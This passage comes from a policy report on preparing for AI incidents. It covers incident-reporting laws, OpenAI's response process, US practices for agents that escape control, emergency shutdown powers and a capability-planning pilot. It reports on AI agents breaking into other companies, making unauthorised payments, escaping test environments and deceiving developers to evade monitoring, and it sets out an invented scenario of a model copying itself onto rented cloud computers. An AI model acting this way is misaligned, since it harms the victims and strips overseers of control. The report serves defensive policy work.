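|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless people referred | 50 | 5,000 |
| Share of referrals that are attackers | 1 in 6 | About 1 in 168 |

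The loose rule flags 20 more attackers than the strict one, but also 4,950 more harmless people, or about 250 for each additional attacker. If the police stop one in five of the attackers they hear about, the loose rule prevents four more attacks, with about 1,240 needless referrals for each. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting. But the police also have to handle 84 times as many cases. If the extra work meant they stopped only one attacker in 15, the loose rule would prevent two attacks, the same number as the strict one.

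Better judgement would help more than changing the threshold alone. Suppose expert reviewers screened the loose rule's referrals and removed nine in ten of the harmless people but only three of the 30 attackers. That would leave 27 attackers and 500 harmless people, or about one attacker in 20 referrals. Skilled reviewers also add to general-purpose preparedness, because they can assess stalking, fraud or threats against officials. Milder responses, such as contacting a parent, make false alarms less harmful, so a company can tolerate more of them.

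### Cyber misuse in 2025 and 2026

Hacking gives a developer clearer evidence to act on than Van Rootselaar's logs did, which contained only conversation. When someone uses an AI agent to break into a network, the developer's logs can contain the attack itself.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity and traced it to a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to its November 2025 report on the espionage campaign, the group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Over ten days the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

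Nearly all of this response relied on general capacity. Anthropic could have used the same investigators, bans and official contacts against a fraud ring. Most of the scenario-specific measures came afterwards, when Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. General monitoring stopped the campaign but didn't prevent the first break-ins, which a better classifier might have prevented.

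Anthropic also faced a much easier decision about whom to tell. A company that receives a mistaken warning spends some time checking its systems, while a mistaken police report can accuse an innocent person of planning a murder. If each check costs $1,000, 250 false alarms for every real intrusion would cost $250,000, which could easily be less than the damage from one serious breach. A developer can therefore set a low bar for warning possible victims of hacking and a higher one for reporting a person to the police. A single rule for all misuse would probably be too strict in the first case or too loose in the second.

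By the autumn of 2026, attackers had found ways to avoid developers' monitoring. According to CyberScoop, the UK's NCSC reported in November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Some attackers used cheap open models. Others bought access to commercial models from illicit resellers, so a ban might close one reseller's account, but the attacker could buy access through another.

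Potential victims of cyberattacks can still defend themselves. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Like the advice that followed AISI's tests, such practice works whichever model the attacker uses. A school can lock its doors, but it has no equivalent protection against a former student with a rifle. Preventing that kind of violence depends much more on a warning reaching the right person early, and an open model will not produce one.

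## What laws and official guidance require

Governments have begun to set rules on which warnings an AI developer must pass on, how quickly, and to whom. The main laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. For the most advanced models, all three combine requirements about named scenarios with requirements for general preparedness.

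The AI Act states its duties broadly, and developers can meet them by following the commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, as Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Meta hasn't signed, but it must still comply with the Act.

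### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. An amendment to the AI Act came into force a week before that date. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will now apply from August 2028. The amendment did not delay the rules for general-purpose models.

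The delay still affects incident reporting. The European Commission's draft guidelines (2025) distinguish the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems from the duty on developers of the most advanced models. Those developers must already report serious incidents, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on one of their models probably won't have to under the Act until late 2027.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

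| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named scenarios | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from help with such weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by a model, or a model evading control | Close to California's |
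| Duty to look for unnamed risks | Yes | No | No |
| Reportable incident | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Harm from one of the named scenarios; death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's |
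| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Powers to act | Demand documents, test the model, order changes or withdrawal from the market, impose fines | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

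The EU defines an incident much more broadly than California does. If a chatbot helped someone kill eight people, the number who died at Tumbler Ridge excluding the shooter, its developer would have to report this in the EU within ten days of learning that the model was involved. The developer probably wouldn't have to report it in California, where the threshold is 50 deaths. Payments by an AI agent to unapproved accounts might also be reportable in the EU, as serious harm to property, but not in California unless the losses were enormous.

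All three laws depend heavily on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the EU's threshold. Better training methods could also produce a dangerous model that stays below it, but the Commission can individually designate such a model as posing systemic risk.

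### How the laws combine the two approaches

Every developer that follows the Code must assess the four risks in the table and list other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. Developers must consider past incidents and near misses when they make this list, then write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. These requirements partly guard against the British mistake of using influenza to represent every pandemic.

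A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely, so much ordinary fraud would not qualify. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, although the AI Office can question its choices.

The Code also requires a developer to estimate, for each risk it divides into levels, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, but the developer must explain its assumptions. Such forecasts have a poor record, which is a reason to update them often and to prepare before the most likely date.

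Other parts of the Code build general capacity. Developers must give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. They must also provide channels for reporting incidents and keep records for at least five years. Samwald and colleagues explain that a company can't reconstruct a serious incident from scratch, because it may have lost or overwritten the evidence by the time it notices the problem.

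SB 53 has a fixed list of catastrophic harms, but it also requires large developers to publish a framework covering security, internal governance and their response to critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The state may therefore learn of a danger before the public can use the model.

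California's rule on deception comes close to requiring developers to report near misses. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The EU Code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, but a developer may have to reassess its whole framework after one.

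### OpenAI's incident process

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, addresses both Californian and European rules, taking its thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion from California and its four risk categories from the EU. These thresholds are much lower than those in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework, which covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law has therefore made OpenAI plan for a wider range of harms.

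The incident process has five steps:

1. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press.
2. Staff decide whether it is an AI safety incident, judge its severity and notify the appropriate teams.
3. Response teams contain the incident and investigate its cause, scope and effects.
4. The company addresses the underlying causes and may write a retrospective.
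5. Staff determine whether any law requires a report, gather the information and send it within the deadline.

OpenAI's internal definition of an incident is broader than the legal ones, so staff can respond before anyone has settled the legal question. This general capacity also helps with events the laws leave out. In practice, developers often have to begin the fifth step, reporting, before they finish the other four. If a model has disrupted critical infrastructure, the EU requires a first report within two days, when the root cause may still be unknown. The Code accepts an incomplete first report, but the developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

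The public framework doesn't specify how quickly staff must complete each step or who can stop a model. It also describes separate plans for safety and cybersecurity incidents. That division was awkward in the July breach because OpenAI's own agents carried out the intrusion.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, but the EU Code requires it to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no detailed risk levels for manipulation. It believes monitoring after release is often more useful than testing beforehand. The legal duty to consider this specific scenario has therefore led mainly to general monitoring.

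### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov, the title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order tells US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and documents other than statutes. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the order's number as 14434. The term doesn't limit the practices to systems more intelligent than people.

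The practices cover both control incidents and near misses. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. National Law Review distinguishes control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where the computer system is the target. The AI system's actions may also cause a cybersecurity incident at another organisation. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, like those made by the payments agent.

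| Stage | Practices | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation. | Limit agents to approved network addresses and watch for ways to copy model weights. Rate incidents by severity, hold drills and use outside auditors. Start a training run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Define what each agent may do. Try to defeat the monitors, and assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it. |
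| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Shut down unwanted activity. | Keep the weights, logs and blocked actions. Have people, and models from another family, check the key facts. Stop affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and revoke credentials. |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Rebuild from verified copies, test the controls, and record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. |
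| Report | 8. Work with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. | Send victims timelines and transcripts. Meet legal duties, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate. |

Most of these measures work regardless of what the agent was trying to do, but they cover only one class of incident. They would do little about a person who uses an obedient model to plan a murder. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* cites CyberScoop's observation that the guidance followed a summer in which several companies reported models escaping from test environments. Like OpenAI's repairs after July, the guidance reflects recent incidents.

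The rule that senior leaders must be satisfied before a restart resembles one of OpenAI's remedies. The agencies also recommend shutdown policies for when monitors fail or someone tampers with them. A developer that follows this advice treats the loss of monitoring as a warning sign in itself.

The guidance is less useful to victims. According to TechRadar's opinion piece, four developers disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and about half involved actions that affected an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Many companies delete logs after 90 days, so a company notified that late would have had less than a week to save its oldest evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in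 May.

### NIST's plan for a broader guide

NIST also plans to update its general incident-response guide, Special Publication 800-61. According to MeriTalk, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Theft of a model's weights would fall under Part A, while an agent's payments to the wrong accounts would fall under Part B, even if nobody had broken into a system.

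This division makes sense because responders to a theft first ask how the intruder got in and what they took, while responders to a harmful mistake first ask what the model did and whether it will do it again. But an agent that escapes and breaks into another company creates both problems, so the two parts will need a shared escalation procedure.

NIST has set no deadlines for the update. According to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), NIST published the guide in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025. AI developers can't wait eight years or more for new advice. The October practices appeared only five months after NIST's May workshop, which suggests that it can publish short guidance on one class of incident much faster than it can revise a general manual.

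The road map also covers logging, information sharing and exercises. Workshop participants wanted companies to preserve prompts, outputs and records of agents' use of tools, but worried about the sensitive information in them. ExecutiveGov adds that a model may behave differently under the same conditions, so investigators can't rely on recreating an incident once the logs are deleted.

### China's emergency system

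China fits AI into an existing all-hazards system. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The government applies these phases to natural disasters, industrial accidents, epidemics and threats to public order, and its 2025 national emergency plan includes AI security among the risks.

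Since November 2025, China has also required operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. These deadlines are far shorter than Europe's, though a report made within an hour will often include little more than notice that something is wrong. Officials have a ready chain of command because the national plan includes AI, but the plan doesn't by itself provide engineers who can contain an AI agent.

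### After a report arrives

Critics of reporting laws object that a report does not stop an incident. If an AI agent of unknown origin were breaking into hospitals' computers in several countries, someone would have to find out whose it was, and someone would have to cut it off. If its developer couldn't or wouldn't stop it, someone might have to order a shutdown.

Developers have the best evidence for attribution, but they may not know they have it. The EU's deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that looks carefully. Until then, victims and investigators have to work from the attacker's traces. The AI Office could help by asking every major developer to search its logs. In July, however, the information came from OpenAI. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write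 the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The developer, the victims and the companies that host their systems usually have to contain an incident themselves. Regulators will rarely hear about it in time to help. The July agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, while the EU's deadline for reporting a serious breach is five days.

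Of the three recipients, only the AI Office belongs to a body that can order a model off the market. That body, the European Commission, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can do so over a new risk only after an evaluation raises serious concern, and officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The leaders of the Code's drafting had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit. Withdrawing a model from the European market also wouldn't stop a copy running in a California laboratory.

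SB 53 sends California's incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response and has a warning centre staffed at all hours. The office could quickly alert hospitals and the police, but the law gives it no authority over the AI model involved. Europe's reports go to a regulator that has this authority but little experience of emergencies.

Incident reports are less useful when harm happens fast than when it develops slowly or could happen again elsewhere. A warning about stolen weights can help other companies look for the thief. Reporting duties also give developers a reason to keep logs and assign responsibility before an incident, which helps them respond even if the regulator does nothing with the report.

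### The dispute over emergency powers

Governments could close part of this gap by giving officials the power to halt a model or cut off its computing resources. Soares reports that US lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to have a "kill switch" for severe risks. The dispute is over who could order its use and on what grounds.

Supporters of broad powers can argue that incidents are hard to foresee. Like a scenario-specific plan, a law that allows a shutdown only after an AI-assisted biological attack or cyberattack doesn't cover other kinds of emergency. Officials may also have to act before they can prove which model is responsible, and a legislature can't pass a new law in the first 13 hours of an emergency. A developer may hesitate to switch off a profitable product when most of the harm falls on other people.

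Advocates of narrow triggers worry about mistakes and abuse. Hospitals and businesses may depend on the model that officials switch off. A government could use a vaguely defined emergency to punish a company it disliked or to help a competitor. Developers also have a reason not to report an incident if the report can lead to an open-ended shutdown. A halt to all advanced models would hurt defenders too. Hugging Face, for example, needed AI to analyse its attacker's actions quickly.

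A rough calculation shows how much these side effects matter. Suppose that once a decade, a shutdown order would prevent $10 billion in damage from an emergency. A narrow law that covers half the forms the emergency might take would prevent $5 billion on average, while a broad law would prevent the full $10 billion. If each mistaken order costs $500 million, the broad law is better as long as officials make fewer than ten mistakes per decade. But if companies hide problems because they fear a shutdown, and the broad law then prevents only $6 billion, two mistakes are enough to remove its advantage.

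Legislators can also limit an emergency power without narrowing the conditions for using it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in almost any serious emergency if the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of ministers putting them before it. A similar law for AI could let officials halt one identified model for a few days on limited evidence, but require a court's approval and much stronger evidence for a longer or broader halt.

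The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to develop a system in which companies give the government access to certain advanced models 30 days before releasing them to anyone else. The order bars agencies from using this system to require approval before release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the reduction from 90 days in an earlier draft because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Early access may reveal a danger, but the order does not let officials stop a release.

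### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A disclosure on 5 December tested these voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The companies had told the US government about the discoveries first and consulted it about what to publish and when. The government mentioned the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, three days before the companies spoke publicly. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the NSA called on owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers.

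The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. This makes it harder for an attacker to repeat the work, but it also means a bank's security team can't tell which of its systems are most exposed. The team can still adopt the new standards as advised, because doing so doesn't require those details.

It isn't clear that any of the incident-reporting duties in the three laws applied. Nobody had announced a death, a break-in or a loss of control, and researchers were deliberately testing what the models could do. The disclosure seems to have depended on the companies' willingness to talk to the government and on existing relationships. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that allow experts from several agencies to run tests in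 classified settings (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The June order also called for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

The most valuable preparation was a scenario plan for a different danger. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 because a powerful quantum computer could break older cryptographic methods. The new standards rely on different mathematics, so they also protect against the weaknesses that the AI models found. South Korea's laboratory preparations after MERS were similarly useful beyond the danger that prompted them. But the standards protect only systems that use them, and the companies had not planned to finish moving theirs for several years. They have now brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

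The new standards may not remain suitable, either. Several of them depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and Anthropic has recently published papers on lattice cryptography. The companies say that the weaknesses are unrelated to those papers and don't affect the standards. Still, organisations would be wise to build systems that let them replace one cryptographic method with another. This general capacity would help if researchers found a flaw in the new standards.

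The companies and the government coordinated less well on whether the research should continue. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend it, and the agency did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In their statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. However, they restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

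This was a relatively easy test because both companies were American and willing to cooperate, no attack was under way, and a replacement for the vulnerable cryptography already existed. A developer in another country could find the same weaknesses and tell only its own government, or tell nobody.

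## Capability-based planning, from US homeland security to AI

Officials can use capability-based planning to work out what a government would need to be able to do once an AI incident is reported. They imagine many emergencies, list what responders would have to do in each one, and look for abilities that keep coming up. For example, firefighters would do much the same work after a terrorist attack on a chlorine tank as after the derailment of a train carrying chlorine. Planners don't have to agree on which emergency is most likely, because they use the scenarios only to find out what responders need.

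### Fifteen scenarios and 36 capabilities

In December 2003, President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to develop a national preparedness goal covering terrorist attacks, natural disasters and accidents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's work in *Homeland Security* (2005). The White House's Homeland Security Council had written 15 National Planning Scenarios for DHS to start from. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including an improvised nuclear bomb, anthrax sprayed into the air and a cyberattack. The other three were a major earthquake, a major hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

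DHS listed the tasks that each scenario would require and removed the duplicates, which left more than 1,600. It worked with state and local responders to pick out about 300 critical ones and group them into a Target Capabilities List of 36 abilities. In the influenza scenario, for instance, officials have to coordinate medical services, immunise people and keep the public informed. The list includes mass prophylaxis, which means getting preventive treatment to everyone affected in time to save lives.

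GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were useful for both terrorist attacks and other disasters. DHS agreed, and estimated that responders would have to perform about 80% of the tasks whatever the scenario. One expert told GAO that managing the scene at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 had combined the familiar routines for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. Of the six capabilities specific to terrorism, five, such as analysing intelligence, were for preventing attacks, and one was for protecting critical infrastructure.

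So a set of scenarios dominated by terrorism still produced a mostly general list, which is good evidence for the method. But the imbalance left gaps. The council had excluded floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, and other emergencies that it thought responders were already well prepared for. Every prevention capability was about terrorism, even though maintaining levees can prevent some floods. GAO found that many tasks for reducing damage in advance, which can include stricter building codes, came under the capability for protecting infrastructure from terrorists.

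The imbalance would have mattered even more if planners had ranked capabilities by how many scenarios called for them. A capability useful only against terrorists could have scored 12 out of 15, and one useful only against hurricanes 1 out of 15. DHS told critics that it had never meant the scenarios to predict events or rank risks, and had wanted them to cover the full range of response needs. That is a reasonable way to list capabilities, but it doesn't help decide which to buy first. GAO couldn't tell how DHS would decide that without considering how likely each emergency was.

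In the 2005 fiscal year, Congress provided almost $2.4 billion for the three main terrorism grants and about $960 million for all-hazards programmes, so about 71% of this money was for terrorism. Congress and the president had told DHS to emphasise terrorism, so the scenarios didn't cause this split. Of 39 emergency departments that answered GAO's question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards, though the sample wasn't representative. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that complaints like these might have predicted the federal response to Hurricane Katrina.

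### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Katrina struck Louisiana on 29 August 2005, 18 days after GAO released its report. The response is weak evidence about the Target Capabilities List, because DHS had published only an interim version of its goal that spring and didn't expect the supporting programmes to be fully running until October 2008. The hurricane is a much better test of how useful a correct scenario is.

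Louisiana's emergency planners had worried about such a storm since 1998, when Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. In August 2000, they asked FEMA to fund a plan. FEMA didn't respond at the time, and the project stopped and started for years because of budget problems and because FEMA staff were reassigned to homeland security, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Katrina. When the money arrived in March 2004, the state had about six months to spend it.

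Officials usually write a plan before testing it with an exercise, but Louisiana had so little time that it used the exercise to write the plan. In July 2004 more than 300 officials worked through an invented storm called Pam, which flooded New Orleans, killed 67,000 people and forced hundreds of thousands from their homes. A contractor turned their notes into a 120-page draft within two weeks. Sean Fontenot, the state's chief planner at the time, told a Senate committee in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that the team had never expected a complete solution and would have been satisfied with a "70 percent start".

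FEMA had considered the original proposal too expensive, so the state had cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Leaving out evacuation was defensible because other studies had covered it, whereas hardly anyone had planned for the period after the flood. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel. The workshop on transport didn't take place until late July 2005.

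| Need | What planners foresaw | State of the plan in August 2005 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating people without cars before the storm | About 100,000 people had no transport | Left out of the exercise | The city didn't provide the transport it had promised |
| Moving people to shelters after the flood | 600 buses and 1,200 drivers, in place 50 hours before landfall | "Less than 10% done" | No level of government had arranged enough buses |
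| Rescue and medical screening | Crews would take people to high ground, then to triage centres | Draft, with the medical part updated days earlier | Crews rescued thousands this way and used two of the three planned centres |
| Distributing food and water | Large numbers of people would need supplies | Planners considered it complete | The National Guard used lessons from Pam, but FEMA's supplies fell short |

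FEMA staff did use the plan. At 9 a.m. on 27 August they circulated slides warning that Katrina would exceed Pam's projections. But the storm was then about 45 hours from landfall, so the 50-hour deadline for the buses had already passed. The following night, staff at the federal coordination centre searched the plan and found tasks for federal agencies that nobody had started.

In the earlier formula, the plan had an excellent fit (f) but prevented a much smaller share of the loss (s) than a finished plan could have. The value of a plan doesn't rise steadily as planners complete more of it. Suppose a city has boats that can rescue 30,000 people a week, medical staff who can screen 25,000, and buses that can take 3,000 to shelters. Only 3,000 people a week would reach a shelter. The city could double that number by doubling its buses, but more boats wouldn't raise it.

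Katrina killed far fewer people than the Pam exercise had projected. The storm passed about 15 miles east of New Orleans, and most people who had cars and wanted to leave had already gone. Rescuers also saved about 60,000 people. According to the Senate report *Hurricane Katrina*, the Coast Guard rescued 33,000, and Louisiana's wildlife and fisheries department, with help from other states, rescued 21,000. Organisations that use boats in their everyday work carried out about 90% of the rescues. The city's fire department had no boats and its police had five, because the city had repeatedly refused to pay for more.

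The rescues also show that a general capability can still be too narrow. Search and rescue was among GAO's 30 all-hazards capabilities, but the federal response plan focused on finding people in collapsed buildings. Teams that do this are useful after an earthquake or a bombing, but they need boats or helicopters to reach people stranded on roofs in a flood.

Congress ordered reforms in 2006, and a presidential directive replaced the 2003 order in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*. DHS replaced the target capabilities with "core capabilities", which the *National Preparedness Goal* (2011) describes as an evolution from the old list. The new list includes mitigation (measures taken before a disaster to reduce its damage), which fills one of the gaps in the 2005 version. FEMA's *Core Capability Development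 Sheets* (2020) lists 32 core capabilities, three of which apply to every part of preparedness: planning, public information and warning, and operational coordination.

### The 2026 pilot for AI

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI. They blamed the 12 terrorism scenarios for skewing the American list, and wanted a more transparent way to choose scenarios. They described each of four threat classes with three yes-or-no questions, or axes. Three axes have eight possible combinations of answers, and the team looked for a scenario to match each one.

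| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Is access concentrated? |
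| Cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is access concentrated? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

This design makes planners consider cases they might otherwise miss, such as a biological disaster that an authorised user causes by accident. If several scenarios matched a combination, the team used the most severe. Four classes with eight combinations each would give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations apparently had no scenario.

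The team defined a capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain" is a function and "computing power" is a target, so one capability is a government's ability to cut off the computers on which a dangerous model is running. The team identified 65 such pairs. For each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates, and then give two scores from 1 to 3:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, raters leave the rest blank.
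- *Deployable*: could a competent government use it in time without having prepared for it?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?
- *Effectiveness*: from 1 for a negligible effect to 3 for changing the course of the crisis.
- *Externalities*: from 1 if the action costs only money and effort to 3 if it does severe harm, such as harm that lasts for years.

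Each scenario also has a severity of 1 (national), 2 (a global catastrophe) or 3 (a threat to humanity's existence).

The team published totals but not the rating for each scenario, so this example uses invented scenarios and scores. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's machines to rented cloud computers, and the capability being scored is cutting off computing power.

Raters score a capability at the first point in the scenario when three conditions are met: the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. At first nobody has noticed the copies, so the government can't act. Twelve hours later the developer discovers what has happened and calls the authorities. The copies are still running at two domestic cloud companies, so all three conditions are now met.

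Shutting down the rented machines would stop every copy, so the effectiveness score is 3. The capability is necessary because the developer doesn't control those machines. Some of the cloud companies' other customers would lose service for a day or two, so the externalities score is 2.

Raters then ask how long the government could wait before the action became less effective or more harmful. If the model reaches foreign cloud companies on the third day, the government has until the second day to find the right officials, obtain legal authority and identify the machines. It probably couldn't do this without preparation, so the capability isn't deployable. The table adds three scenarios.

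| Invented scenario | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Externalities | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: model copies itself to rented computers | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B: model controls data centres that hospitals also use | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C: criminals run a hacking model on thousands of hijacked home computers | Yes | No | No | 1 | 3 | 1 |
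| D: outbreak starts after its makers have finished using a model | No | – | – | – | – | 2 |

A government can now apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

| Rule | Conditions | Scenarios that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | A | 25% |
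| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | A | 25% |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | None | 0% |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | A, B | 50% |
| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, severity 3 | B | 25% |

A cautious government that used the do-no-harm rule would never build this capability, while one worried about missing something irreplaceable would give it high priority. A government doesn't need the deployable rating to apply any of the rules, but can use it afterwards to see which of the chosen capabilities it has to start building before a crisis.

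In the actual pilot, the choice of rule usually made little difference. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in only about one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing deployed models passed in about nine (32%). Coordination therefore seems to help a little in many crises, while containment is decisive in fewer. If a full study confirms this, governments could start on coordination before they agree on which AI risks worry them most.

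For the 13 capabilities the team rated, the gap between what a crisis would require and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss-of-control scenarios and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological and 36% for cyber scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. A government with 11 of those 12 could still be hampered by the one it lacked, as New Orleans was when it had boats but too few buses.

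Scenarios within a class differed about as much as scenarios from different classes, so a single plan for "loss of control" may not cover the whole class.

These results are very tentative because there are so few ratings and the team assigned them all. Rating all 65 capabilities in all 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments, and a reliable study would need several raters for each one. The team experimented with language models as raters but thinks someone should check their ratings against experts' before relying on them.

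More ratings wouldn't solve every problem. Because every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios would still affect the ranking. A capability that helps in all eight loss-of-control scenarios and no others would score 25% in a library of 32. If someone added eight more loss-of-control scenarios in which it helped, it would score 40%, even though the actual risks hadn't changed. The rules also don't account for price, since an action that costs only money gets the best externalities score whether it costs $10 million or $10 billion. And they don't specify when a government should start building a capability.

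### Plans for one class of AI incident

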